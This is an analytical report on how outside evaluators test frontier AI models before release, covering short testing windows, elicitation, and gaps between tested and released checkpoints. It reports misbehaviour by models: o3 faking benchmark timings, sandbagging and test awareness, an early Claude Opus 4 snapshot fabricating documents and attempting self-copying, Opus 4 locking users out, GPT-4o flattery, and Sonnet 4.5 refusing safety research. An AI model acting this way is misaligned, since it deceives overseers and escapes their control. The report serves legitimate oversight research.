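Some people inside AI companies think outside evaluators are slow. Asked about plans to use them, one employee at a leading lab reportedly said the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. The remark is anonymous and second-hand, but the argument behind it is reasonable. A developer's staff have worked with the model for months, know its habits, can retrain it, and don't have to wait for an account. METR accepted part of this argument in its 2024 guidelines, where it supplied some basic scaffolds but expected labs to have "significantly better" ones. Outside testing also takes up the company's time. Anthropic said that an early collaboration with METR required significant science and engineering support on its side.

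Much of the developer's advantage comes from more time and information, though, and a company can give evaluators more of both. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, for the GPT-5.6 Sol tests. An evaluator that starts from the developer's best scaffold can spend its time looking for what the developer missed. If outsiders need weeks to learn what the staff already know, that is a reason to start them earlier.

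Developers may not find the upper limit either. The METR researcher who commented on the o1 figures also noted that new scaffolds had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release. Once a model is public, thousands of people experiment with it for as long as they like, which no company's internal team can match.

Outside testing also serves a purpose that better elicitation by the developer can't. METR notes in its guidelines that a company might adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the relevant ability. An outsider who actively works to improve the model's performance makes that harder to get away with. Charnock and colleagues add that outside reviewers can expose blind spots in a company's tests and badly chosen danger thresholds.

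The objection is strongest against a negative result from a short outside test. If the developer's own team is better at eliciting the model and has already found a dangerous ability, an outsider who finds nothing in a week adds almost no information. If the developer's team also found nothing, the outsider's result adds some information, but less than it would after a month's work. METR suggested checking directly by giving the model to another team and seeing whether it can significantly beat the reported score. Published comparisons of that kind, between developers and outside evaluators working on the same model, would be better evidence than either side's confidence in its own methods.

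### Automated testing and longer tasks

Automation already saves evaluators a lot of reading. For the DeepSeek and Qwen tests, METR had an AI model, o4-mini, score each run for cheating from 0 to 10, and people inspected the runs that scored 8 or more. They confirmed 38 attempts at cheating among nearly 6,300 runs. METR instructed o4-mini to give a lower score whenever it was unsure, so the method was more likely to miss a subtle cheat than to raise a false alarm. In October 2026 AISI announced Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, pick out what deserves a closer look, and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators can work faster with such a tool, but they still make the judgements themselves.

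Designing tests has been harder to automate. In November 2026 METR asked AI models to design new evaluations. Its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed an account in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for the kind of judgement an evaluator uses to decide whether a strange result comes from a bug, cheating or a new ability.

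Tasks also have to get longer. An evaluator needs some tasks that the model fails, because a test is too easy if the model solves everything. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI had only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and that the longest took 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

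AISI caps the tests it uses to calculate time horizons at 2.5 million tokens, compared with 100 million on its simulated networks, to keep a comparable trend line across models. It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. A capped test is quicker and still shows whether one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how dangerous the better one is.

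In November, METR added tasks that take people far longer than its earlier ones, along with more open-ended work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) still describe the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

Time horizons have been doubling about every four months. If that continued for a year, a test that now needs 16-hour tasks would need 128-hour tasks. An AI agent working four times as fast as a person would finish one in 32 hours, which fits into a two-week window but leaves little room for re-runs. A human expert would need more than three working weeks to attempt the same task once, and METR wants several people to try each one. This rough projection suggests that preparation time will grow faster than testing time.

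Automation will probably keep shortening the time it takes to run a familiar test on a model not much stronger than the last one. But if a model is too strong for the existing tasks, the evaluator first has to build harder ones. If the model solves the hardest task on the first day, two more weeks of access will help only if the evaluator has harder tasks ready or can write and check them before the window closes.

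## What evaluators concluded when time was short

Evaluators who run out of time before finishing their work still have to tell the developer something. In public statements from 2025 and 2026, some report a score and warn that the model can probably do better. Some fill the gaps with information from the developer or with the general trend in AI progress, and others narrow the question to one they have time to answer. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no assessment.

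### Scores that set a minimum

METR had access to GPT-4.5 for a week in February 2025 and estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes. According to OpenAI (2025), METR "ran quick experiments" with a scaffold optimised for a different model, o1. A scaffold that suits one model can lower another's performance, so GPT-4.5 may well have been capable of more. METR could check its score only against some results OpenAI had shared, which placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. METR's numbers fell in the same range.

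METR was more open about its limits two months later, with o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quotes METR as writing that it tested the models in "a relatively short time" with "simple agent scaffolds", and that it expected better scores "with more elicitation effort". This caveat mattered more for o3 than it would have for GPT-4.5, which was weaker than models OpenAI had already released. METR found o3 more capable than any other public model. Its time horizon of about an hour and a half was above what METR had projected from earlier trends, and METR could not tell how much higher the true figure might be.

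METR caught o3 cheating despite the short testing window, and findings like this are valid however little time the evaluator had. In one task, the model had to make a GPU operation run faster. OpenAI reports that in 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short runtime.

More testing days would not have settled whether o3 was underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that cheats to raise its score might also do this. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but thought it might not show there and that detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

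OpenAI's summaries of the GPT-4.5 and o3 evaluations both end by warning that testing a model after it is fully trained lets outsiders give only "limited safety assurances". They suggest testing during development, testing for sandbagging, and allowing for known gaps in elicitation. Of these, only the elicitation gaps depend mainly on the number of working days. METR also wrote that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", a criticism of the whole method that another month with o3 would not have answered.

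### Conclusions that lean on the developer

METR reached much firmer conclusions about GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. It received the first checkpoint four weeks before release and, for some tests, could read the model's reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It also asked OpenAI a list of questions, called the "assurance checklist".

According to OpenAI, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, significantly mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or keep itself running outside human control. METR expected this to remain true after another improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. These conclusions were about what the model could not do, which a minimum score does not show.

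OpenAI answered questions that testing had left open. Evaluators who have tried a few scaffolds cannot know whether a much better one exists, but OpenAI stated that it knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved GPT-5's performance. It also stated that it had put no direct pressure on GPT-5 to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning traces, which evaluators cannot determine by reading them. METR needed this second assurance to interpret its sandbagging results. An automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs, but people who read some of the traces found GPT-5 reasoning about being tested, in one case correctly identifying the test.

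Extra time does not explain most of the improvement, since by its own count METR worked on o3 and GPT-5 for three weeks each. METR credited the background information with giving it "much higher confidence" than in its earlier pre-release evaluations, and in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) it also credited the checklist. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, attributing "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models" to increased access and better evaluation science. Increased access may include the earlier start, but the comparison with o3 suggests that what METR learned from OpenAI mattered more than the number of days.

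Conclusions of this kind depend on the developer's honesty and on how well it knows its own model. In its next OpenAI evaluation, METR said it had assumed the company's assurances were true and had not independently verified them. Because some of the information was confidential, OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on it. METR asked readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

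Even four weeks before launch was late for the risks METR was studying. A model that can sabotage research or escape human control is dangerous while still inside the company, and a thief could steal its weights before launch. METR noted that if it had found such a risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before METR received access.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR relied much more heavily on outside information. Because the model's cheating had left METR without a robust measurement, METR inferred from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. The inference is reasonable, but anyone with the same scores and trend could have made it without running METR's tests. It would also fail for a model that broke sharply from the trend, which is when an outside test is most valuable.

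### A smaller question

METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and chose a more limited task. It had already judged that a modest improvement on GPT-5 probably could not automate AI research or survive outside human control. It therefore asked whether the new model was a modest improvement, and whether OpenAI's next six months of development were likely to stay below the danger level.

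METR could tolerate a lot of measurement error in judging whether the model's time horizon was long enough to pose the risks it had in mind. It estimated the horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, then checked whether this was too low. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting successful cheating as legitimate raised the original estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for those risks, so a twofold error in the estimate would not have changed its conclusion.

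That margin helped, because the last days were rushed. On November 12, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR shared a preliminary report two days later. METR also couldn't complete an exact comparison with OpenAI's own scaffold, which it attributed to infrastructure problems. The failed runs it reviewed by hand came from an earlier checkpoint.

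This narrowed the assessment's scope. METR did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse. It also left out sabotage of the developer's own work, which it had covered for GPT-5, because a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the company. Its forecast assumed that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. Small steps from one model to the next can also add up to a large one, so an evaluator who relies on this approach needs to repeat the full assessment from time to time.

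METR forecast a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol two months after that date, and the model's result was either below that figure or far above it, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

### Testing alignment at short notice

UK AISI and Apollo had little time to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would deceive people or sabotage work. They had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the short notice and, in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, thanked its outside testers for sharing results "often with a very rapid turnaround".

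Some evidence about Sonnet 4.5 came later, in early 2026, when UK AISI used it as a comparison in testing Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with 62% of safety research tasks, and Opus 4.6 refused to help with 26%. Such refusals could slow down efforts to make AI safer.

UK AISI did that work in three working days. It found no instance of Opus 4.6 sabotaging research, but listed several reasons for doubt, which Anthropic published alongside the result. UK AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and the model might sabotage work extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. The model might also behave differently because it knew it was in a test. Opus 4.6 is harder to evaluate than Sonnet 4.5 in this respect, because it mentioned being evaluated in fewer interactions (2.3% against 11.4%) but was better at picking the test out of a pair of conversations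 when asked (80% correct against 62%).

Apollo ran into the same difficulty. It received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. The model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo could learn little from its good behaviour about how it would act in real use. Apollo would have needed new experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time". Chen quotes Apollo's decision "to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

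UK AISI published a finding after three working days, while Apollo, with up to twelve calendar days, published none. UK AISI asked whether the model would sabotage research in a set of existing scenarios, and it could answer that while warning readers not to generalise. Apollo judged that its results could not support any conclusion about alignment. This prevents anyone from citing the test as a pass, but readers can easily miss an inconclusive test that takes up little space in a system card of more than 200 pages.

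Anthropic had more ways to investigate the problem. Its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, watched how its behaviour changed, and concluded that a much less test-aware Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse. This partly answers Apollo's question, but the finding comes from the developer, and an outsider would need access to the model's internals to check it.

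### What a clean week is worth

A clean result is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the test would probably have missed it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that the model has the ability, and that a week of testing would detect it 40% of the time if it were there and would never raise a false alarm. If the testers find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls only to 13%. In general, with a prior chance *p* and a detection rate *d*, the remaining chance is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). A test with a 90% detection rate would lower the chance from 20% to about 2%. If the model can recognise the test and hide the ability, so that *d* is 5%, the chance falls only to 19%.

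Nobody knows *d* in practice, but evaluators can estimate part of it by planting known cases and counting how many they catch. METR used a monitor to look for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. It flagged seven of the new model's runs, and people judged all seven to be false alarms. The earlier test makes this better evidence than an untested monitor would have given, but a real sandbagging model might hide its reasoning better than the artificial examples did. METR also had visible reasoning for only 81 transcripts, and it drew no confident conclusions from them.

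Short tests are still useful in some cases. A week is often long enough to reveal crude failures such as easy jailbreaks or open cheating, so finding none makes them less likely. A clean result is also stronger evidence when the model is far below the danger level, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was, because elicitation would have to be very poor to account for the gap. When an evaluator runs the same tests on an older model, as UK AISI did with Sonnet 4.5, the comparison can show a change in behaviour even if neither score is accurate. The comparison is less reliable if the new model is also better at recognising the tests.

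### How far the developers' replies go

Companies test their own models for much longer than any outsider does. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 for dangerous capabilities throughout its training, then on early post-trained checkpoints, and finally on the launched model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training and several without it, and used the best score of any snapshot in its final assessment. For measuring how well a model does on known tests, one more week of outside testing adds little.

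The company's own conclusion is not necessarily secure. OpenAI, too, describes its GPT-4.5 results as a lower bound. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software that evaluated the model, analyse the results and fix problems. It thought the risk was small in this case, but warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it and that hurried teams might accept code they didn't fully understand.

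The model had also roughly reached the limits of Anthropic's benchmark tasks for automating AI research. The company concluded that it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought it could, though some believed it might with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) supported the release but thought that Anthropic's process "is breaking down". Longer internal testing makes up for the limited hours outside evaluators have, but the company is still judging its own product.

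Anthropic also weighs outside results alongside automated tests, uplift trials and expert red teaming. Its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decide which safety standard the model needs. This is reasonable, since a single botched test shouldn't decide a launch, but it also means that a missing outside result doesn't delay one. Apollo reached no conclusion about Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. In its later risk report, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic cited external testing among its grounds for finding no evidence of dangerous hidden goals. Apollo's work could not support that claim, so the claim depended more on UK AISI's three working days of testing.

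The case for short windows is stronger when the upgrade is small. At the time of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment only for a "notably more capable" model. A model qualified if its improvement on automated tests of risky abilities was equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Sonnet 4.5 fell below the threshold, but Anthropic still ran automated tests across the main risk areas. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and few people would argue that GPT-4.5 needed two months of outside testing when stronger models were already on sale.

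A small gain in ability can come with a larger change in behaviour. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, as not advancing the capability frontier, but rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. An evaluator given only a few days because the capability gain was modest might have too little time to examine the change in behaviour. The developer also judges the size of the upgrade before outsiders have tested it. A short window is easier to justify if the evaluator can confirm early that the upgrade is small, and can ask for more time if it isn't.

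### Whether the criticism grew in 2026

METR complained about the time it had to test o3. A year later, in 2026, it made no such complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol and called its arrangement with OpenAI "an excellent step forward". It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed cases of the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice worse. But METR warned that if later models show far fewer faults, it will want to know whether they have improved or learned to avoid detection. It considers this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

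UK AISI and Apollo were still short of time with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, but cautious wording alone doesn't show that things have got worse. In their joint report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) already called their results preliminary and a "partial assessment", and told readers not to treat them as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The bigger change in 2026 is that Apollo declined to assess one model and METR could not robustly measure another. In both cases the model's behaviour during the tests was a large part of the problem, and lack of time made it worse for Apollo. These two evaluations, among only a handful, don't establish a trend.

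## Differences between the tested model and the released one

An evaluator's conclusions apply to the version of the model it tested, which may differ from the released one in its weights, settings, instructions or tools. The company can also replace the released model later without changing its name.

### What can change after testers get their copy

| Change | New weights? | Usual effect on capabilities | Usual effect on tendencies |
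|---|---|---|---|
| Further reinforcement learning | Yes | Raises them, though unevenly | Can improve or worsen them |
| Added or repaired safety data | Yes | Small, except that refusals can lower test scores | Large, since that is its purpose |
| Reasoning effort | No | More effort usually raises them | Uncertain |
| System prompt | No | Usually small | Often large |
| Tools and scaffold | No | Often large | New opportunities to act on existing tendencies |
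| Later update under the same name | Usually | Either direction | Either direction |

Reinforcement learning doesn't raise every ability at the same rate. When Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, some did better on tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and others on hacking or autonomy. The company compiled the scores of all the snapshots into the report it used for its safety decision. An outside evaluator with only one snapshot can't do that, and that snapshot may be weak in the area the evaluator tests.

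GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run with extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computing power could materially affect the risk.

The system prompt can greatly affect what a model agrees to do. The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw in early snapshots of Opus 4 consistently required a custom system prompt. One prompt cast the model as a dark-web shopping assistant, and in the simulation it searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts, so no test before release can cover them all. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5's rules on asking users to confirm risky actions in the system message, partly so it can update them quickly. The model could therefore become more or less careful without any change to its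 weights.

Better tools and scaffolds mostly make a model more capable. In METR's tests, OpenAI's o1 with a simple scaffold seemed to do worse than a public model. With a slightly adapted scaffold, which chose among six options at each step, it performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. Tools also give a model more ways to act. In test scenarios where users did something seriously wrong, Opus 4 often took drastic steps, such as locking people out of systems, if it had a command line and an instruction to take initiative. The same tendency would do less harm in a chat without tools.

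Filters and monitors can also change late, sometimes after outside testing has ended.

### o1 and the near-final checkpoint

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024. The system card (OpenAI, 2024) reports results from two checkpoints, a near-final one and the released one. External red teaming used the near-final checkpoint, as did the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging catastrophic risks. OpenAI ran its tests of refusals, jailbreaks and the model's reasoning on the released checkpoint.

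OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied because the changes between the tested and released models were "incremental post-training improvements" in following formats and instructions. Both had the same base model, meaning the model after pretraining. OpenAI's argument is good for tests of knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in pretraining. It is weaker for tests that require long tasks with tools, because following instructions is part of the ability being measured.

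OpenAI ran its hacking tests on a near-final version of o1, giving it twelve attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges. The model solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones. The older o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. This was one of the skills OpenAI improved in o1 before release, so the released model would probably have scored higher.

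The released o1 probably wouldn't have scored high enough to change OpenAI's low rating for its cybersecurity risk, because o1-preview had received the same rating with better scores than the tested o1. However, the released o1 might have scored higher than o1-preview too, and the system card includes no hacking test results for the December 5 checkpoint.

METR tested a version of o1 that OpenAI describes only as "an earlier checkpoint". A METR researcher later confirmed that METR had not evaluated the released o1 or the more expensive o1-pro. The failures METR counted as spurious included failures to use the provided tools correctly, and better instruction-following might have prevented some of them. METR's result may therefore understate the released model's capabilities, because elicitation was limited and the checkpoint was older.

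Readers learned about the two checkpoints on December 19, two weeks after the launch, when OpenAI added a breakdown of tests by checkpoint to the o1 system card. On December 17, OpenAI had already released an improved o1 that the card explicitly doesn't cover.

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, defended the company by arguing that the Preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to showcase its abilities. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had described a model substantially worse than the one it released. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because testing a weaker checkpoint for safety can hide a danger, while showcasing one only loses the company some publicity.

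OpenAI narrowed the gap between the tested and released models for o3-mini, a smaller model it released soon afterwards. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, only the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and all the other evaluations used the launched model. Automated tests are easier to repeat on new weights than studies that require recruiting people and collecting their answers again. OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations based on the older checkpoint "remain valid", again because the later changes were small and the base model was the same.

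### Claude Opus 4 and the advice not to deploy

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo didn't think these attempts would have worked, or that the model could cause a catastrophe this way, but it advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

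Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It thought Apollo's findings arose largely, though not entirely, because the snapshot readily obeyed harmful system prompts. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

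Anthropic restored the dataset, but it didn't think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the problem also required several other changes to its safety training. Early snapshots had complied with almost every request for deceptive apps, such as one selling sham medical products. The final model complied with such requests about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

A separate problem arose because the pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment on AI deception. An early checkpoint sometimes adopted the persona of the deceptive AI in those transcripts. Anthropic trained the model on the same prompts with better answers, which removed most but not all of this behaviour. The model would also generally continue copying itself out of Anthropic's control if it believed it had already begun. Anthropic added training against this "very late", and the behaviour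 was still largely present at release. The company didn't consider it an immediate threat, because it trusted its security and because the model rarely started such attempts on its own.

Anthropic released the model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, Anthropic believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models.

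Apollo Research compared the early snapshot with the released version on the same seven tasks and published the results after the release, with Anthropic's permission, in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. When the prompt gave the model a goal without emphasizing it, or gave it no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early snapshot, a statistically significant drop. When the prompt told the model to pursue its goal above everything else, the released version did better on four tasks and worse on three, and the overall change was not significant.

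Anthropic's retraining therefore worked in the more ordinary setting but made little measurable difference under pressure. Even the lower rate was higher than that of every Sonnet model Apollo tested, so Anthropic was somewhat optimistic in believing that the model was roughly in line with others.

Apollo was also unsure about its advice because it had not known how Anthropic trained the model or which safeguards would be used with it, and it found it hard to predict real behaviour from artificial scenarios. It later wrote that it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic had largely done that. Some readers of the system card misunderstood the original advice, which concerned a snapshot that Anthropic later changed.

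Early testing was useful because Apollo warned Anthropic while there was still time to retrain the model. But at launch, the only evidence that the retraining had worked came from Anthropic.

### One name, several models

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the version it previewed in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by the nonprofit ARC Prize, reports the preview's results on the organization's benchmark of reasoning puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The preview solved 75.7% of a 100-task set with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computing power.

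ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and products, and the amount of computing power used for the preview was not available to ordinary users. It had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but had not trained the released model directly on them.

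A drop of 35 points on 100 tasks is too large to be chance, but the two tests differ in too many ways to show how much each change contributed. The preview's and the released model's low settings were not equivalent, and ARC Prize had not tested a preview without the special training. Reasoning effort clearly mattered, since the released model scored 12 points higher at medium effort than at low. The medium score is slightly too low, because the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks and ARC Prize counted the rest as wrong. At high effort it returned only 37 answers, so ARC Prize didn't rank the result.

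The tested o3 model was stronger than the released one on this benchmark, while the tested o1 model was probably weaker. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a released model will be at least as capable as an earlier version. In a safety test, using a stronger model than the released one is the less harmful error, since it leads to unnecessary caution.

A model can also change long after its launch. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT and had been released eleven months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

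The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explains that OpenAI unintentionally trained GPT-4o to flatter users by giving too much weight to their immediate thumbs-up ratings. The programmer Willison (2025) notes that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. The red-teamers who tested GPT-4o in 2024 could not have evaluated an update that OpenAI trained months later, but readers cannot tell this from the name "GPT-4o" on a published evaluation.

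The problem also affects comparisons between models. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI compares the new model with the latest versions of its older models, and warns that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

### How far tendencies move during training

Some of the largest measured shifts come from o3. In March 2026, OpenAI published results from checkpoints it had saved while using reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. OpenAI's earlier work had shown that this kind of reasoning affects how often the model misbehaves, so two evaluators running the same test on different checkpoints could reach different conclusions.

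OpenAI also compared a late checkpoint from this stage with the deployed o3, and the results moved in opposite directions:

- In one scenario, the model had a strong incentive to falsify records that exceeded a permitted limit. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of attempts to 0.7%.
- In another, the model learned that scoring too well on a test would block its deployment. Misaligned actions, here deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

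The late checkpoint had received no safety training, so it was further from release than the copies outsiders usually get, and the figures are a poor guide to how much a near-final model will change. But they show that a later version may not behave better in every respect, even after safety training.

The fall to 0.7% is also hard to interpret. The model may have learned to behave well, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about being graded. OpenAI's researchers found such thoughts written down in 54.9% of attempts before and 2.7% afterwards. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the two explanations apart.

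Deliberate safety training can change a model's tendencies quickly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for hidden misalignment that OpenAI and Apollo developed, along with a training method to reduce it. Across 26 tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. If a developer applied such training after outside testing, the evaluator's figures would be out of date. Any new figures would need checking too, because the models were increasingly able to recognise the tests.

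More recent work suggests that ordinary training can have the opposite effect. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, a July 2026 paper found that the reinforcement learning used for real products makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. An evaluator can't tell from a model's past behaviour how much this tendency will grow with further training.

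### What the labels tell a reader

Developers and evaluators use many labels for the copies they test, and seldom define them.

| Label | Example | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "Earlier checkpoint" | METR's tests of o1 and o3 | How much earlier, and what changed afterwards |
| "Early snapshot" | Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4 | How much training remained |
| "Near-final checkpoint" | Apollo's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking | Whether the last changes affected the tested behaviour |
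| "Representative launch candidate" | SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | How the developer judged it representative |
| "Representative final checkpoint" | Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 | Whether its weights were identical to those released |
| "Final checkpoint" | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether the settings and safeguards matched the product |

"Final checkpoint" is the most informative of these labels because it refers to particular weights. "Representative" is a judgement about similarity, and a developer may have good evidence for it, such as matching scores on its own tests, but Apollo's list of past evaluations includes no such comparison. None of the entries gives the date of the tested checkpoint or how much training followed. For GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and several other models, Apollo's summaries give only the model's name.

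Labels such as "early" and "near-final" can also mislead because training doesn't always move in a straight line. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a developer that sees a model cheating may fix the faulty grader, return to a checkpoint from before the problem began, and train again from there. If the evaluator received its copy from the abandoned branch, the released model doesn't descend from the tested one. The two may still be very similar, but the time between them would be a poor guide to how similar they are.

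OpenAI says that by default it gives outside assessors models "intended to be public or production-ready", which covers more than the exact weights it will release. Its sample contract also treats unreleased "versions and snapshots" as confidential. An evaluator who tests an early copy and then the public model may therefore need OpenAI's approval to publish the comparison, even after launch. Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to publish such a comparison for Opus 4. These comparisons are the best way for readers to learn what a company's labels mean in practice.

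### When a result carries over

A test result carries over to the released model if the later changes are too small to alter the conclusion. This depends partly on how close the score was to the level that would worry the developer. If that level is 60% and the model scored 10%, a modest improvement in following instructions won't matter, but if the model scored 55%, the same improvement could change the conclusion.

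It also depends on what the evaluator found. A dangerous ability in an early copy is likely to remain in the released weights unless the developer has deliberately removed it, although safety training may hide it behind refusals. A failure to find an ability is less likely to hold for the released model, because further reinforcement learning may add the ability. Good or bad behaviour in an early copy is also an unreliable guide to the released model, as the Opus 4 and o3 results show.

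Running the same test on both copies is a more direct check, but small differences take many tasks to detect. Suppose the tested copy solves 40% of a set of *n* independent tasks and the release checkpoint solves 50% of another set of the same size and difficulty. These numbers are illustrative. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.4 × 0.6/*n* + 0.5 × 0.5/*n*) = 0.7/√*n*

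To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the ten-point gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. That requires at least (1.96 × 0.7/0.10)², or about 190, tasks on each copy. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 14 points, so the data would be consistent with anything from a 4-point fall to a 24-point rise.

With 200 tasks on each copy, a measured gap of ten points is large enough to be statistically significant. But if the true gap is ten points, the measured gap will be smaller about half the time, and the test may miss it. An 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap takes nearly 400 tasks on each copy.

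The number of tasks needed to detect a difference between the two copies rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Telling a 40% success rate from 45% takes about 750 tasks on each copy, while telling 40% from 60% takes fewer than 50. Showing that a rare tendency has doubled from 1% to 2% takes about 1,100 runs on each copy. Automated scenarios make that feasible, since Apollo ran 30,000 in three days with GPT-6 Astra. But few evaluators have hundreds of independent tasks that each take a model many hours. Repeating the same few tasks gives a better estimate for those tasks but doesn't show how the model has changed on others.

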